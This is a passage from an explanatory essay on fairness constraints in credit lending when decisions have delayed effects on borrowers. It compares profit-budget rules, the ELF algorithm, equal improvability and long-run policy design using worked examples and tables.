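The reduction relies on a mixture of classifiers having the average of its members' rates, which no longer holds when the constraint is on a delayed effect. Suppose a group of people each have a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and one repayment raises that chance to 85% while a default lowers it to 30%. One classifier lends at 70% and above, so next year it accepts the 70% of these people who have repaid. Another lends only at 85% and above, so it accepts none of them in either year. The average of the two rates is 35%. But if the bank picks one of the classifiers at random for each person each year, it accepts 60% of them next year. Half get a loan this year, and the 70% of them who repay qualify under both classifiers next year, which is 35% of the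 group. The other half qualify under only the first classifier, so half of them are accepted next year, which adds 25%.

The problem becomes linear again if the bank fixes next year's rule in advance. If next year's threshold is 80%, a loan now to someone with a 70% chance of repaying raises their chance of acceptance next year from zero to 70%. For someone with an 85% chance of repaying, a loan lowers their chance of acceptance from 100% to 85%. The bank could use these numbers as costs, but the constraint would then assume a rule that the bank might not want to use next year. Reinforcement learning, which was used to limit the wealth gap in the Eutopia simulator, avoids this difficulty but needs many rounds of trial and error.

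Training a model to meet a fairness target for next year can also favor decisions that harm people. De Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues consider a measure that, like equal opportunity, counts only refusals of people who would succeed. If being refused lowers people's scores more than defaulting does, a stricter threshold can improve next year's figure, because the people it refuses become less qualified and no longer count as wrongly refused. This is unlikely for credit scores but more plausible in their medical example, where an ineffective treatment does no harm and untreated patients get worse.

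### The largest gain for a given loss of profit

Liu and colleagues suggest dropping equal rates and maximising group A's gain directly:

maximise Δμ_A, subject to (highest possible profit − profit) < budget

The best rule is provably still a threshold on the score. The bank lends to group A until it reaches the group's best selection rate or runs out of budget. Group B does not appear in the solution, so the bank keeps lending to it as before.

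In the worked population, raising group A's selection rate from 15% to its best rate of 30% takes 15 more loans. These lose half a unit each on average, or 7.5 units in total, which is 1.9% of the bank's highest possible profit. Group A's mean then rises by 8.4 points. Demographic parity costs 17% of that profit and lowers the group's mean by 6.6 points. If the bank gave up only 1% of that profit, it could accept about 23% of group A and raise the group's mean by 7.9 points.

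This rule is far better for group A's mean score, but it leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between the selection rates, so someone who wants equal access to credit would find it inadequate. It also does little about the gap in scores, which grows by 31.7 points, compared with 32.8 without the rule. A regulator would also have to rely on the bank's estimates of Δ, and Liu and colleagues say the rule's usefulness for regulation depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

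### Testing a model before using it

A bank may have no formula for Δ but still have records of what happened to past applicants. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present an algorithm for this case called ELF, short for Enforcing Long-term Fairness. Each record must contain the applicant's features, label and group, the old model's decision, and a later measurement I, such as the person's savings rate two years afterwards. The condition for group A is

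g(θ) = τ − E[I | G = A] ≤ 0

where θ stands for the new model's parameters and τ is the level that the group's average must reach, for example its average under the old model. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test in step 3. ELF doubles the margin of error at this stage, which makes a later failure less likely.
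3. Use the second part to estimate g(θ) for that model, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the estimate.
4. Return the model if the limit is below zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The records contain outcomes under the old model, so ELF reweights them to estimate outcomes under the new one. Suppose the old model accepted a certain type of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would accept them 60% of the time. ELF gives the outcomes of those the old model accepted a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the outcomes of those it refused a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

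Weber and colleagues prove that the probability that ELF returns a model that breaks the condition is at most δ, which the user chooses. They also prove that, with enough data, ELF almost always finds an acceptable model if some model meets the condition by some margin.

The number of records needed depends heavily on that margin. Suppose a bank once lent to a random half of group A at every score, and now sets δ at 5% and requires only that the mean not fall. A rule that accepts the top 30% of the group has a true gain of 8.4 points, and needs about 650 members of group A in the second part of the records to pass nine times in ten. A rule that accepts the top 50% has a true gain of 0.9 points and needs about 108,000. The 52.5% rule from the combined constraint would fail about 95% of the time however many records the bank had, because its true gain is zero.

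Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster care system. The models predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and these predictions might influence who received financial aid. The researchers required the average delayed impact on Black youth and on white youth to be at least as good as under the old model, with δ at 10% for each condition. They ran 500 trials and compared ELF with Fairlearn, the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression, and an earlier algorithm that tests static constraints in a similar way.

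ELF never returned a model that broke either condition. The other methods always broke the condition for Black youth and often broke the one for white youth. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate and the other methods' models were above 90%, but the difference shrank as the data grew. With fewer than 1,000 records, ELF returned no model, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time.

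The failure rates are weaker evidence about Fairlearn than they appear. Weber and colleagues made up the delayed impact, which in the main experiment was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus noise that no model could affect. A group's average impact therefore depended only on how often the model made a positive prediction. Fairlearn and the other methods failed because they made fewer positive predictions for Black youth than the old model had, which their constraints did not prevent. A positive prediction could never hurt anyone in this experiment, so it did not test whether ELF can prevent over-lending. It does show that ELF can find a pattern in the records that nobody specified in advance.

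ELF's guarantee also assumes that the effects of decisions have not changed since the bank collected the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear. The guarantee also requires the old model to have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers, including most neural networks, give every label a probability above zero. But this meets the requirement only if the bank drew its decisions from those probabilities instead of using a fixed cut-off.

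Weber and colleagues also explain how to test static constraints and a minimum accuracy in the same run, so a bank could require both demographic parity and no decline. They left experiments with static constraints to later work. The test can cover figures other than the average, such as the median or the outcomes of the worst-off members of a group.

### Giving refused applicants an equal chance to improve

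The methods so far deal with what loans do to borrowers, while *Equal Improvability* (2022) deals with the applicants a bank refuses. It requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group could gain acceptance with a limited amount of effort. Only features that people can improve count, such as income. This excludes age, which people cannot change, and features like marital status, which they can change without affecting whether they repay.

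Suppose effort can move applicants in the worked population up by at most one row of the table. With no fairness constraint, the bank's threshold is an 80% chance of repayment, so only refused applicants with a 70% chance could reach it. They make up 18% of refused applicants in group A and 33% in group B. Demographic parity at a 70% selection rate reverses the gap, because all refused applicants in group A are then one row below their group's threshold, while the share in group B is still 33%.

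The reduction cannot enforce this condition, because the set of refused people changes with the classifier. *Equal Improvability* instead adds a penalty to the training loss. For each refused person, the algorithm computes the highest score they could reach within the effort limit, then penalises differences between the groups in those scores. The paper's three penalties are based on covariance, on a smoothed estimate of the share who could gain acceptance, and on the average loss in each group. The table gives results for logistic regression with the loss-based penalty. The disparity is the largest difference between any one group and all groups combined in the share of refused people who could improve enough to be accepted.

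| Data | Error without and with the penalty | Disparity without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22.1%, 24.6% | 11.7 points, 0.2 points |
| German credit, over and under 30 | 22.0%, 23.7% | 4.1 points, 1.5 points |
| California incomes, men and women | 18.4%, 19.3% | 3.1 points, 0.6 points |

The German test set had only 200 people, and the bank would refuse only some of them, so its figures are rough.

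The paper also simulates many rounds in which refused people improve their scores. In three of its four starting populations, demographic parity and most of the other fairness rules brought the groups' scores closer together than unconstrained training did, and equal improvability closed the gap fastest. But the main simulation leaves out defaults and assumes that people make more effort the closer they are to the threshold, which favours rules that leave more of a group's refused members near the threshold. In a second simulation with different dynamics, most of the existing fairness rules widened the long-run gap between the groups, while equal improvability still reduced it.

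Equal improvability does not limit how many people a lender refuses. A lender could refuse 90% of group A and 10% of group B and still satisfy it, as long as the refused people in each group were equally likely to be within reach of the threshold. Equal improvability therefore makes more sense as an addition to another constraint than as a replacement for one.

### Aiming for a fair long-run state

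*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) starts with a policy maker describing the long-run state they want, such as equal credit scores in both groups. An optimiser then looks for one fixed lending rule that leads to that state from any starting point.

This works because, under certain conditions, a population that changes according to fixed probabilities settles into the same stable state wherever it starts. The earlier model of qualifications is a simple case. Suppose 10% of qualified people stop being qualified each year, and an unqualified person has a 30% chance of qualifying after a loan. After a refusal, the chance is 5% in group A and 10% in group B. If the bank wants 60% of each group to be qualified in the long run, 15% of unqualified people must qualify each year, so the bank must lend to 40% of the unqualified people in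 group A and 25% of those in group B.

If 30% of group A is qualified at the start, about 53% is qualified after five years and 58% after ten. To reach equal qualifications, the bank permanently treats unqualified people in the two groups differently, which violates equalised odds.

Rateike and colleagues tested the approach on the 2003 credit scores, divided into four levels. They assumed that a repayment was likely to raise a score and that a default left it unchanged. Their rule maximised profit while requiring equal opportunity in the long run. Scores converged to the same state within 200 steps from all ten random starting populations. The rule ended about as fair as a lender that retrained at every step under an equal-opportunity constraint, which reached equality by lending to everyone. It made only slightly less profit than a lender with no constraint.

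The long-run target did not guarantee fairness along the way, and Rateike and colleagues warn that early unfairness could damage public trust. A second rule, which maximised people's ability to repay while avoiding long-run losses, was fairer than the equal-opportunity rule for about 40 steps but then became highly unfair. If each step is a one-year loan, 40 steps is most of a working life, and few people would accept unfair treatment now for equality in 200 years.

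The method requires the bank to know how every decision changes people's scores, and those effects must stay the same until the population settles. If the optimiser shows that no fixed rule leads to the chosen state, Rateike and colleagues argue that changing the rule over time would not reach a stable version of that state either. The policy maker then has to choose a different goal.

### What each method needs to know

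| Method | What the bank must know | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No-decline constraint in the reduction | The average effect of a loan at each score | Relative harm, and effects after one round |
| Profit budget | The same, and the profit at each score | Gaps in selection rates |
| ELF | Past outcomes, and the probability of each past decision | Decisions the old model never made |
| Equal improvability | Which features people can improve, and with how much effort | How many people the bank refuses, and what loans do to borrowers |
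| Long-run policy | How each decision changes scores, now and in the future | Fairness before the population settles |

ELF needs the fewest assumptions about how loans work but the most unusual data. Few banks make random decisions and then spend years following the people they refused. Creating such data can be objectionable, and de Almeida Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. Rateike and colleagues point out that few data sets follow people over time. Expert judgement can substitute for the missing data, but it may only confirm what the experts already believed.

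### When the outcome model is wrong

The no-decline constraint does not protect against errors in Δ. When it binds, the bank lends right up to the harm threshold, so any error in the wrong direction causes active harm. If a default removes 165 points rather than the assumed 150, the 52.5% rule lowers group A's mean by 2.6 points. The bank could plan for a 165-point loss, but this would cap group A's selection rate at 47%, and under demographic parity group B's rate would have to fall to 47% as well.

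Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm which optimises a fairness measure based on predicted outcomes may reduce the measured gap by exploiting prediction errors, while the true gap stays the same. The same could happen with Δ, since an optimiser favours applicants with large predicted gains, and some of those predictions will be too high. The bank should therefore check the final rule on outcomes it did not use to estimate Δ.

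Bias in the bank's estimates is a more serious objection, because it is one of the reasons for having a fairness constraint at all. If the bank underestimates group A, it will also underestimate how much loans help the group, and a rule based on Δ will repeat the mistake. Demographic parity does not use Δ. Return to the case where the bank places most of group A one row too low:

| Rule | Change in A's mean, estimates correct | Change in A's mean, estimates one row too low |
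|---|---|---|
| Profit budget, accepts 30% | +8.4 | +15.8 |
| Parity without a decline, accepts 52.5% | 0 | +17.4 |
| Demographic parity, accepts 70% | −6.6 | +18.8 |

Demographic parity is 3 points better for group A if the bank has underestimated the group, and 15 points worse if it has not. On average, it is the better choice only if the chance of an underestimate is above 83%. That threshold would be lower if the underestimate were larger or if being refused a loan harmed applicants. However, the Federal Reserve found evidence of the opposite mistake, that credit scores tended to overestimate repayment by Black borrowers.

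### Withholding loans for a group's own good

A rule that refuses people because a loan might lower their scores is paternalistic. About half of those it refuses in group A would have repaid. Some may need the money for a car or a medical bill and be willing to risk their credit scores to get it. A constraint based on scores would also miss benefits such as the reduction in hunger in Karlan and Zinman's South African experiment.

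The objection is weaker for an ordinary bank. Without demographic parity, the bank would not have made the disputed loans, because it expects to lose 1.5 units on each. The no-decline constraint removes only loans that demographic parity had made the bank offer.

The objection is much stronger for the high-cost lender described earlier. This lender wants to lend to people with a 50% chance of repaying, and they want the loans. Moving to group A's best selection rate would mean refusing 40 of the group's 100 members, about 20 of whom would have repaid. If the rule protected only group A, it would deny its members the choice of a loan that people in group B with the same chance of repaying could still get. The lender could avoid this by applying the same limit to everyone, but that would override the wishes of more people.

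Changing the loan may be better than refusing it. The bank could offer a smaller loan, or renegotiate the terms with a borrower in difficulty before the debt counts as a default. If either change halved the average drop in credit score from a default, a loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying would no longer lower their expected score. The bank could also tell applicants how often people with similar records default, and let them decide whether to borrow.

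These options still require someone to choose which outcome matters most. Rateike and colleagues recommend involving the affected communities in setting long-run goals. Members of group A could then say how much they value a higher average credit score compared with being able to borrow at all.
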